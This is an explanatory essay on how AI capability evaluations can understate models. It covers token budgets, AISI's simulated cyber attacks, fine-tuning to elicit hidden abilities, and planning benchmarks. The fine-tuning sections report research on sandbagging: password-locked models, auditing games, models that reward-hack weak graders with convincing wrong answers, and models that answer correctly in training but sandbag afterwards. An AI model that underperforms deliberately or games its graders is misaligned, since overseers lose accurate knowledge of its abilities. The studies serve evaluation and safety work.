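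One likely reason is that people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user. However, METR used GPT-5 and not GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for coding and which might work better in Codex. METR doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but it didn't test this. It also thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could improve results moderately.

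This is good evidence against the claim that METR's estimates for these models were far too low because it used the wrong general-purpose scaffold. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds built for one kind of task. Vats and Golev, Dan and colleagues, and METR all compared general-purpose scaffolds, whereas Naptime had a debugger and an automatic check suited to memory errors, and Turtayev and colleagues chose their software by watching what the model tried to use. An evaluator who sees the same failure with several general-purpose scaffolds has ruled out some ordinary defects in the scaffold, but someone with expert knowledge of the task may still get more out of the model.

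## How far do scores rise with a larger token budget?

A larger token budget can add more than ten percentage points to a model's score on one test and almost nothing on another. Every scaffold needs a token limit, because a stuck agent could otherwise run forever, and evaluators often choose a low one to save money. When a run reaches the limit, they learn that the model didn't succeed within that many tokens, but not whether it would have succeeded with more.

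Statisticians call an observation like this censored. Suppose doctors follow patients for five years after an operation. If a patient is still alive at the end, the doctors know only that she survived at least five years. Recording her survival time as five years would make the operation look worse than it is. An evaluator makes a similar mistake by counting every run that reached the cap as evidence that the model cannot do the task. The comparison is imperfect, since every patient eventually dies but some runs would never succeed, however long they went on.

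To tell how far a score could rise with a larger token budget, readers need to know how many of the failed runs reached the cap. Suppose 100 runs are capped at one million tokens, and 20 succeed, 30 submit a wrong answer and stop, and 50 reach the cap. Without the cap, between 20 and 70 runs would have succeeded, because only the 50 that reached it could have turned out differently. If 20 runs had succeeded but only five had reached the cap, the range would be 20 to 25.

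### Reading the curve

If evaluators record the token count at which each run first succeeds, they can work out the success rate for every budget up to the cap. Here are the results for two invented models:

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 12% | 20% |
| 1 million | 20% | 30% |
| 2 million | 28% | 36% |
| 4 million | 36% | 37% |
| 8 million | 44% | 37% |

On a graph where each step along the horizontal axis doubles the token budget, A's results form a straight line and B's level off. Neither can fall, because a run that has succeeded by two million tokens has also succeeded by four million.

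With a pass mark of 50%, both models fail at eight million tokens. A's failure is weak evidence about larger budgets, since one more doubling would take it to 52% if the trend continued. B's plateau is fair evidence that using more tokens in the same way would not get it to 50%. It is not evidence about how B would do with a different scaffold, and the curve may rise again if the remaining tasks need far more tokens. A test capped at two million tokens would also have ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone who can use eight million.

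### Seven tests with larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured how scores change with token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three Anthropic and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests outside cybersecurity. They added earlier AISI results from two cyber tests. All six models used the same simple scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right.

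The table compares the study's caps with those that other evaluators typically use. Where typical caps vary, the comparison uses the top of the range. Gains are averages across the six models.

| Test | Usual cap, in tokens | Cap in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
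| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software tests would improve little beyond the usual token budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for TerminalBench, where the cap rose by a factor of only 1.4. If the gain continued at that rate, a tenfold increase in the cap would add about nine points, not far below FrontierMath's 11.7. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens.

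The starting point also explains why a later AISI summary, *More compute, more capability*, seems to disagree. It reports gains of about 25% on software tasks and about 22% on maths and academic tasks when the budget rises from one million to ten million tokens. One million tokens is far below the top of the usual range for software tasks, so most of the software gain came at budgets that some evaluators already allow.

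On SWE-Bench Pro, when models received feedback, 68.7% of runs succeeded and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. The other 31% ended because another model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Raising the cap again could therefore have added at most 0.3 percentage points under the same rules, although a scaffold that prompted the agent to try something new might have added more. On TerminalBench, 65.8% of runs succeeded and 13.2% ran out of tokens, so the success rate without a cap could have been anywhere from 65.8% to 79%.

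Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that agents could not guess until told to stop. The curves still count any correct answer during a run, even one the model later abandons. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the tests. The curves are therefore more relevant to tasks where the user can check an answer, such as getting a program to run, than to tasks where the user has to trust the model's final answer.

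Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and raising the cap more than 600-fold made almost no difference. The models had no tools on this test, and McFadyen and colleagues suggest that performance may depend on medical knowledge, though grading and the scaffold are other possible causes they mention. Spending the same total on ten separate runs and counting the best raised the share of tasks above a fixed mark from 50% to 78%. Some of that gain may be grading error. The researchers argue that random scoring errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten.

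The test for a plateau is also sensitive to small numbers of successes. A curve counts as level if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget. On the benchmarks with 100 tasks and five runs of each, two successes during that last doubling are enough to put a model above the limit. On FrontierMath, which had only 12 problems in this study, one is enough. Whether a particular model levelled off is therefore much less certain than the difference between HealthBench and TerminalBench.

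### Longer tasks and newer models

AISI had already found large effects in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its joint project with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, as it does for model A above, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Older models gained less, and until November 2025 extra budget had rarely changed results, because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

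Evaluators who tested older models would therefore have had good evidence for a low cap, but the same cap would have misled them about the next generation. The later study found a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. On HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, however, a model's release date had little relation to how steeply its curve rose once it had started to solve tasks. Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens.

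A low token cap cuts off long tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens.

AISI adds that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a human an hour and billions for work that takes a week. The fitted exponent implies a smaller increase, with a 40-hour week needing at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. Censoring may explain part of the gap. The comparison can include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, so it leaves out the tasks that need the most tokens, and the fitted exponent is probably too low.

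The token cap also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, like METR's but at an 80% success rate. For the best current models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is uncertain and probably longer than any task the models attempted.

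In the same May post, AISI used the 2.5-million-token cap because a fixed cap makes models comparable over time, and because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledged that results under the cap understate what the models can do. With the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six tasks that take people more than eight hours. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

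### The Last Ones

AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", shows how a token cap can hide what an agent is able to do on a single long task. The agent must complete 32 steps, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving between machines, to take data from a protected database. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines and the agent starts with no passwords. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

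No model that AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A curve of completed attacks would have been flat at zero up to that point, and an evaluator who stopped at 10 million might have mistaken it for a plateau. The average number of steps completed was more informative because it rose with the budget even at budgets well below those at which any run finished the attack.

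AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did not finish in any of its ten runs, but by the calculation used earlier for twenty failures, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%.

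The results changed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished two of ten runs, and AISI later put it at three. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six. Chance could easily explain the difference between three and six out of ten, but the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that the earlier version had failed to finish. In April, AISI had not concluded from that failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network rather than on the industrial control equipment that was the target.

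AISI's publications differ on whether the newest models have levelled off. In its April post, AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve beyond 100 million tokens, and in May it thought the same of recent models. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, short of completing the simulation, while three of the other four models were still improving. They had five runs per model, and one more step in one run during the second half of the budget would have reversed the finding that it had levelled off. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it does not establish that a model could break into a well-defended company.

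### Compaction and lower bounds

An agent can use a budget of many millions of tokens only if its scaffold manages the conversation. Some of the models AISI tested had a context window, or input limit, of 200,000 tokens. The scaffold resends the conversation on every turn, and AISI's totals count the resent text, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens uses another ten million in fewer than 100 turns. AISI also used compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that a run can continue past the limit and each turn uses fewer tokens.

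OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated networks when the scaffold used compaction, and concludes that a scaffold without it would understate what certain models can do. If scores stay flat as the token budget grows in a scaffold without compaction, the reason may be only that the agent lost track of what it had found. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it wants evaluators to include its own scaffold, Codex, when they test its models, but the point about compaction applies to anyone's scaffold.

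OpenAI also cites AISI's simulated attacks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and scores were still rising at the larger budget. In such cases, OpenAI advises evaluators to report the score as performance under that scaffold and budget, and to call it a lower bound. Following this advice requires at least stating the budget, but 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed for their seven tests gave no token limit.

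OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate may still matter if attempts are cheap. AISI spent about $10 on an average run at its 50 million token limit. If a model succeeded in 5% of such runs, each success would cost about $200, which many attackers could afford. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises as more tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. They suggest setting the budget at the low point to avoid overspending. That makes sense for someone who wants cheap successes, but an evaluator who stops there may wrongly conclude that the model cannot do tasks it solves only with a larger budget.

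## Can fine-tuning show that no hidden ability remains?

Fine-tuning can make it much less likely that a model has a hidden ability, but it can't rule one out. Unlike a larger token budget, it changes the model's weights. It works best when evaluators have correct examples of the task. In *supervised fine-tuning*, evaluators train the model on questions with good answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

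Evaluators regard fine-tuning as a stronger test for hidden abilities than prompting because it does not depend on finding the right prompt. Training on a few examples may bring out an ability that none of their prompts did.

This use of fine-tuning assumes that a model with the ability needs only a small change to its weights to show it, while a model without it needs much more training to learn it. If a little training doesn't raise the score, the model probably lacks the ability. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gives this some indirect support. Training 5% of the weights of Google's Gemma 3 made it express distress, a hidden behaviour researchers already knew about, about as much as training all of them did. Getting it to answer English questions in modern Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, required training at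 least 25%. But Gemma could presumably write Greek already, so the comparison is more about habits than abilities.

Fine-tuning a model on some facts also seems mostly to bring out related facts that it already has, and it can miss some of those. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a model to match biological terms to their identifiers, then testing it on 379 pairs that were not in the training data and that it had originally got wrong. During training, the model began to answer about 22 of them (5.8%) correctly. Nearly all of these were among the 40 or so that it had sometimes got right before training, when the researchers sampled its answers at a high temperature. At least 18 of those 40 or so stayed wrong throughout training.

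A higher score after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to make this distinction precise.

### Tests on models with a known hidden ability

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. To find out how often fine-tuning misses a hidden ability, researchers need models that they know have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. These password-locked models do a task well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. The researchers tried to recover the ability without the password, then compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

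On programming and mathematics, supervised fine-tuning on a few good solutions, and often on just one, recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. On explaining errors in code, fine-tuning never raised the score to the level the model reached with the password, probably because the model could not imitate the example explanations well.

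The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, no matter how many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used training examples from an earlier version of Claude.

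Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise correct answers but doesn't need examples of them. It often recovered most of the hidden ability, provided that the locked model already got some answers right. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never found a good solution. In one method, the model made 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best tenth of the attempts in each round. If a model answers correctly once in a million attempts on average, there is a 97% chance that all 32,000 attempts fail, which leaves no correct answer for the training to reinforce.

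Other methods can match fine-tuning on password-locked models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted part of a model's internal activity instead. On eleven such models, this recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores. Accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level until the adjustment passed a threshold, then rose. An evaluator who tries a weak method and sees no improvement therefore can't assume that a stronger one would fail too. Simpler methods may recover only part of the ability, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports for prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply.

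### Training with a weaker supervisor

The good examples for programming and mathematics in the 2024 study came from GPT-4, which was much stronger than the models tested. Evaluators of the most advanced models may have no stronger model to write such examples. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes how Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker model would be enough. They used versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that gave plausible wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming tasks. The supervisor, which wrote example answers and graded the model's attempts, was either GPT-4o-mini or the still weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The team that built the sandbagging models knew how the other team would train them and could prepare for it.

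| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised, on Llama 3.1-8B's answers | Down to 40% on mathematics |
| Supervised, on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost always failed |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |

Reinforcement learning alone failed for two reasons. With a weak supervisor as grader, the models learned to get high scores with convincing wrong answers. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a test or its grader to score well. With ten verified answers, the grading was reliable, but the models never tried a correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's answers got the models to try correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reinforce.

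Ten verified answers recovered almost as much as the two-stage method did. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore get better results by paying experts for ten reliable solutions than by collecting thousands of doubtful ones.

These results depended on the models treating training and deployment alike. When the researchers made a model able to tell the two apart, the share recovered with the very weak supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly in training and continued to sandbag afterwards. Evaluators who can check the answers given during training will still see the ability, even if the model sandbags later. They could miss it if the supervisor is too weak to tell right answers from wrong ones.

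### Detecting sandbagging and removing it

AISI, with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could tell which models were sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and the blue team had to identify them. In 160 person-hours without training the models, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed a sandbagger and flagged all three normal models, one of which was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that did nothing.

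In the next phase the blue team could train the models on up to sixteen correct solutions, and it used one per task. This recovered all the ability that one sandbagging model, Cedar, had hidden. The other, Oak, underperformed only on the InterCode-CTF security puzzles. The researchers confirmed after the contest that training on one solved puzzle would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools. Training on other tasks did not change Oak's puzzle score, and the team wrongly judged Oak honest. Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found that training a model on examples from a subject in which it was not underperforming did little to restore its performance in the subjects where it was.

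An evaluator in the blue team's position might have reported that fine-tuning had found no hidden ability in Oak. That would have accurately described the training but misled readers about Oak, so evaluators need to state which task the training examples came from. Training to stop refusals did not help with either sandbagger, although it had worked in earlier studies, some of which used training examples much closer to the test.

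Fine-tuning also improved normal models, in one case by 10 points on hard science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same moves and the model could copy one winning game. These gains made it hard to tell which models were sandbagging, and even with fine-tuning the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. That helps with most inability claims, because the evaluator needs the model's best score and doesn't have to know why the earlier score was low.

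Such training isn't always possible, though. Taylor and colleagues warn that examples written by another model could disrupt how a reasoning model works, and that ideal examples may be impossible to write for open-ended tasks such as research.

### How well constructed models represent real ones

All these recovery rates come from models built to underperform, and real cases could be harder. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model, they trained it to imitate, whenever the password was present, a version specially trained on the task. This may have left the ability unusually easy to bring out. In a small test with toy models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. A password-locked model also follows a simple rule, whereas a real sandbagging model might reason about when to underperform and resist the training.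 Taylor and colleagues add that such reasoning could make a real case easier to detect if the model writes it out.

A failed attempt to reveal a hidden ability by fine-tuning is less reassuring if fine-tuning reveals natural hidden abilities less often than constructed ones. An evaluator who starts out thinking a hidden ability is 50% likely should, by Bayes' rule, lower that to about 5% after a failed attempt if fine-tuning reveals such abilities 95% of the time, as a study of constructed models might suggest. If it reveals natural ones only 60% of the time, the evaluator should lower the probability only to about 29%. Nobody has measured this rate for natural cases, because researchers know of only a few.

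### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, so anyone could download and fine-tune it. A useful claim that the model could not do something therefore had to cover fine-tuned versions too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even after robust fine-tuning with the company's own training methods, gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in biological and chemical risk or in cyber risk. In biology, High means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

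*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), describes a hypothetical attacker who has expertise, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing requests and to improve its skills in each field.

The biology scores rose substantially after training. The released model scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, so the original zero had not measured its knowledge. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that skill. In OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model rated below High, by one point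 on one benchmark and scored lower on the others.

Training on 264 hacking exercises barely changed the model's cyber scores. It did slightly better on professional-level exercises, but the gain was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it was given hints. Supervised fine-tuning and letting the model choose among several possible next steps each added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. They think some attackers could make that many attempts offline, but that the number would deter those trying to stay unnoticed on live systems.

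Wallace and colleagues also list reasons their result may be too low. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, and they used simple scaffolds. Many of the cyber failures came from poor time management and giving up too soon, which a better scaffold might reduce. For biology they relied mainly on reinforcement learning, so an ability that never appeared in the model's attempts could have stayed hidden. Someone might also train the model on biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Wallace and colleagues doubt that this would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data did not have those texts filtered out.

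The claim is fairly well supported for attackers with similar resources and methods in 2025. But OpenAI can't recall the weights, and people may later fine-tune them with better methods and larger datasets. OpenAI also left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and could only make recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. Of its 17 recommendations, OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight, including five of the six most urgent. The remaining urgent one was to publish clear criteria for High capability. According to METR, o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on laboratory protocols, seemed especially important to the conclusion. OpenAI said it had set internal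 thresholds in advance but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore compare the fine-tuned model's scores with those of o3 or human experts, but they can't check whether it fell below OpenAI's thresholds.

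## Does the failure of one model show that its method cannot succeed?

One model's failure usually does not show that its method cannot succeed. It counts against the whole method only if every model built that way shares the cause of the failure. The tests of gpt-oss covered one set of weights and the networks that fine-tuning could make from it. Researchers often make broader claims, such as "language models cannot plan" or "AI cannot diagnose patients", which cover every network of the same general type, including those that nobody has trained yet.

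Going from "this model failed" to "language models cannot" extends the claim to newer and larger models, to settings the tester left out, such as longer reasoning or tools, and to networks of the same type trained differently. A success in any of these cases refutes the broader claim. Suppose a researcher tests one of forty models with its reasoning mode switched off. If all forty have such a mode, the test covers one of eighty combinations of model and reasoning setting, before counting prompts, tools or token budgets, and the number grows with each release.

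### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers who study language software had become so wary of hype that they often understated what the software could do. His main example is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who wrote a simple program that adds misleading text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The added text fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people.

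Later papers kept citing this result, often without saying which systems had failed. One award-winning paper from 2020 cited it for a claim about "current deep learning systems". But the systems in the 2017 paper came before modern pretraining, in which a network learns from a large body of general text before it studies a particular task. Bowman compares scores on the original questions with scores on Jia and Liang's two altered sets:

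| System | Year | Original questions | Harder altered set | Easier altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Error rates on the altered sets had roughly halved in two years. Bowman suggested that the best systems of 2021 would do better still, but he was extrapolating, because he knew of no results for them. The table also supports part of the old claim, because XLNet still lost 20 points on the harder set, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. A paper from 2020 could fairly have said that misleading text lowers the scores of neural networks, but not that current networks fail as badly as ReasoNet did.

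BERT, a pretrained network released in autumn 2018, caused a similar problem for longer. It scored slightly below chance on the Winograd Schema test, which asks what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it. DeBERTa, a later network with nearly the same architecture, reached 96%. Bowman randomly sampled ten of the papers at a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. Anyone reading widely in that literature would have been comparing the newest systems' successes with the failures of much older ones.

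In adversarial collection, people write questions while talking to a model and keep the ones it gets wrong, so the model scores zero on the finished set whatever its general ability. Similar models are likely to do badly too. Bowman adds that careful people disagree about some questions, so someone could build a set on which a careful person scores 0%. He therefore considers absolute scores on such sets meaningless as measures of ability.

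Bowman also explained why reports of old failures persist. Researchers deliberately try to reproduce successes on each new generation of models, but not failures. He therefore proposed that reports of failure, but not of success, should say what kind of model was tested, whether it was significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He accepted that hype can do harm, but he worried that a company that can see its system working will stop listening to critics who say that it doesn't, even when their other warnings, such as those about racial bias, are accurate.

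### How far behind are the models that researchers test?

Bowman relied on chosen examples and small samples. Five years later, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, looked for the same problem across a much larger literature. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 results, they kept 18,574 that tested named models on applied tasks, mostly in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. A language model sorted the papers and recorded what each abstract claimed, and two people coded a sample to check its work.

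They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150, to measure the gap between the best model in each paper and the best model available to the public when that paper's researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was about four points larger for each later year of publication.

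The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, so for the others Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose from 10.45 points to 14.84 if they assumed no delay, and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a full year. It was 3.52 among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score. Those papers may not be typical, but they are a reason to treat 10.45 as a rough figure.

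Testing an old model would cause less confusion if papers limited their conclusions to that model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (uncertainty range 47.3% to 57.9%) instead drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads either claim cannot tell how narrow the test was.

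They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did. They found no evidence of this, with an estimated difference of −0.29 points (95% confidence interval −0.79 to +0.20). Given that interval, any extra lag in the negative papers is probably under a quarter of a point, which is tiny compared with the median gap.

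Researchers therefore seem to use outdated models about equally often when they praise AI and when they criticise it. But a sound success from 2023 still shows that some language model can do the task, while a failure from 2023 is only weak evidence about the models of 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that this does not make the negative findings wrong. They reran none of the tests, so they cannot say how many failures would disappear with a newer model. They propose a reporting checklist to make such claims easier to interpret. Researchers have done the retesting in a few fields, and planning is one of the best documented.

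### "Language models can't plan"

In this literature, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A standard example is Blocksworld, where the task is to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time. Programs called classical planners have solved such problems for decades, and other programs can check whether a proposed plan works.

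*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that only about 3% of the plans language models wrote could be carried out and reached the goal. It concluded that the models could not plan "in autonomous mode", meaning without help. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) generalized this, arguing that autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, cannot plan or check their own plans by themselves. It proposed using the models to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

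Kambhampati and colleagues had more evidence than one failed test. GPT-4, the best model in their earlier tests, produced a working plan only about 12% of the time on average. Fine-tuning made no major difference, and prompts that asked for step-by-step work mostly didn't help. Scores fell almost to zero on Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same problems but disguises the names of the actions and objects. Changing the names doesn't affect a classical planner, so the researchers inferred that the models were retrieving something like remembered plans. They also argued that a system that spends the same amount of time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way, because harder problems should take longer.

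In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for them. (LRM stands for large reasoning model.) The best earlier model had solved 62.6% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, and none had reached 5% on the disguised version. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3% of a new version that used random strings as names to guard against memorised answers.

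Part of the old claim still held for o1-preview. On 110 longer problems, each needing at least 20 moves, it solved only 23.6%. When Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 problems to make them impossible, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full but useless plan for 54. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. A classical planner solved every solvable problem, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

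Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) then set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 360 new problems in eight areas from a recent planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 moves. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
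|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, if reasoning models count as language models. Memory may have helped a little, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight areas even with random names. But on the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with ordinary ones.

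Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest one. Gemini also did much worse than the planners in some areas, such as coordinating rovers, where it solved 16 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners ran on one processor core, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

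Even among recent models, testing a different one can reverse the conclusion. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four older sets of planning problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, without added planning software. GPT-5.4 did much worse without the software, but with it solved every problem in three of the four sets. Someone who tested only GPT-5.4, without the software, might have concluded that the old limitation remained.

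Some weaknesses may be more durable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models on 1,040 planning questions in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Their statistical analysis suggests that the questions draw on two separate abilities, and that strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were better at judging which actions are possible and what each would change, but little better at working out which states can ever be reached and which conditions every plan must meet at some point.

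Testing several model sizes from three families supports a general claim better than testing one model. But the largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so the flat trend may not continue among the strongest systems. The models may also have failed partly at expressing their answers. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated judgments were right 50% of the time.

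The older planning results came from models by several companies, which may have made the general conclusion look safer than it was. Ten models can all fail because they lack the same kind of training, just as several elicitation efforts can all fail because they lack the same tool.

### Are reasoning models the same method?

Valmeekam and colleagues did not regard o1 as a refutation, because they thought it was "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models. They described those models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. OpenAI had not published o1's design, so they guessed that reinforcement learning had taught a language model to choose useful chains of thought, and that a new procedure guided it while it answered.

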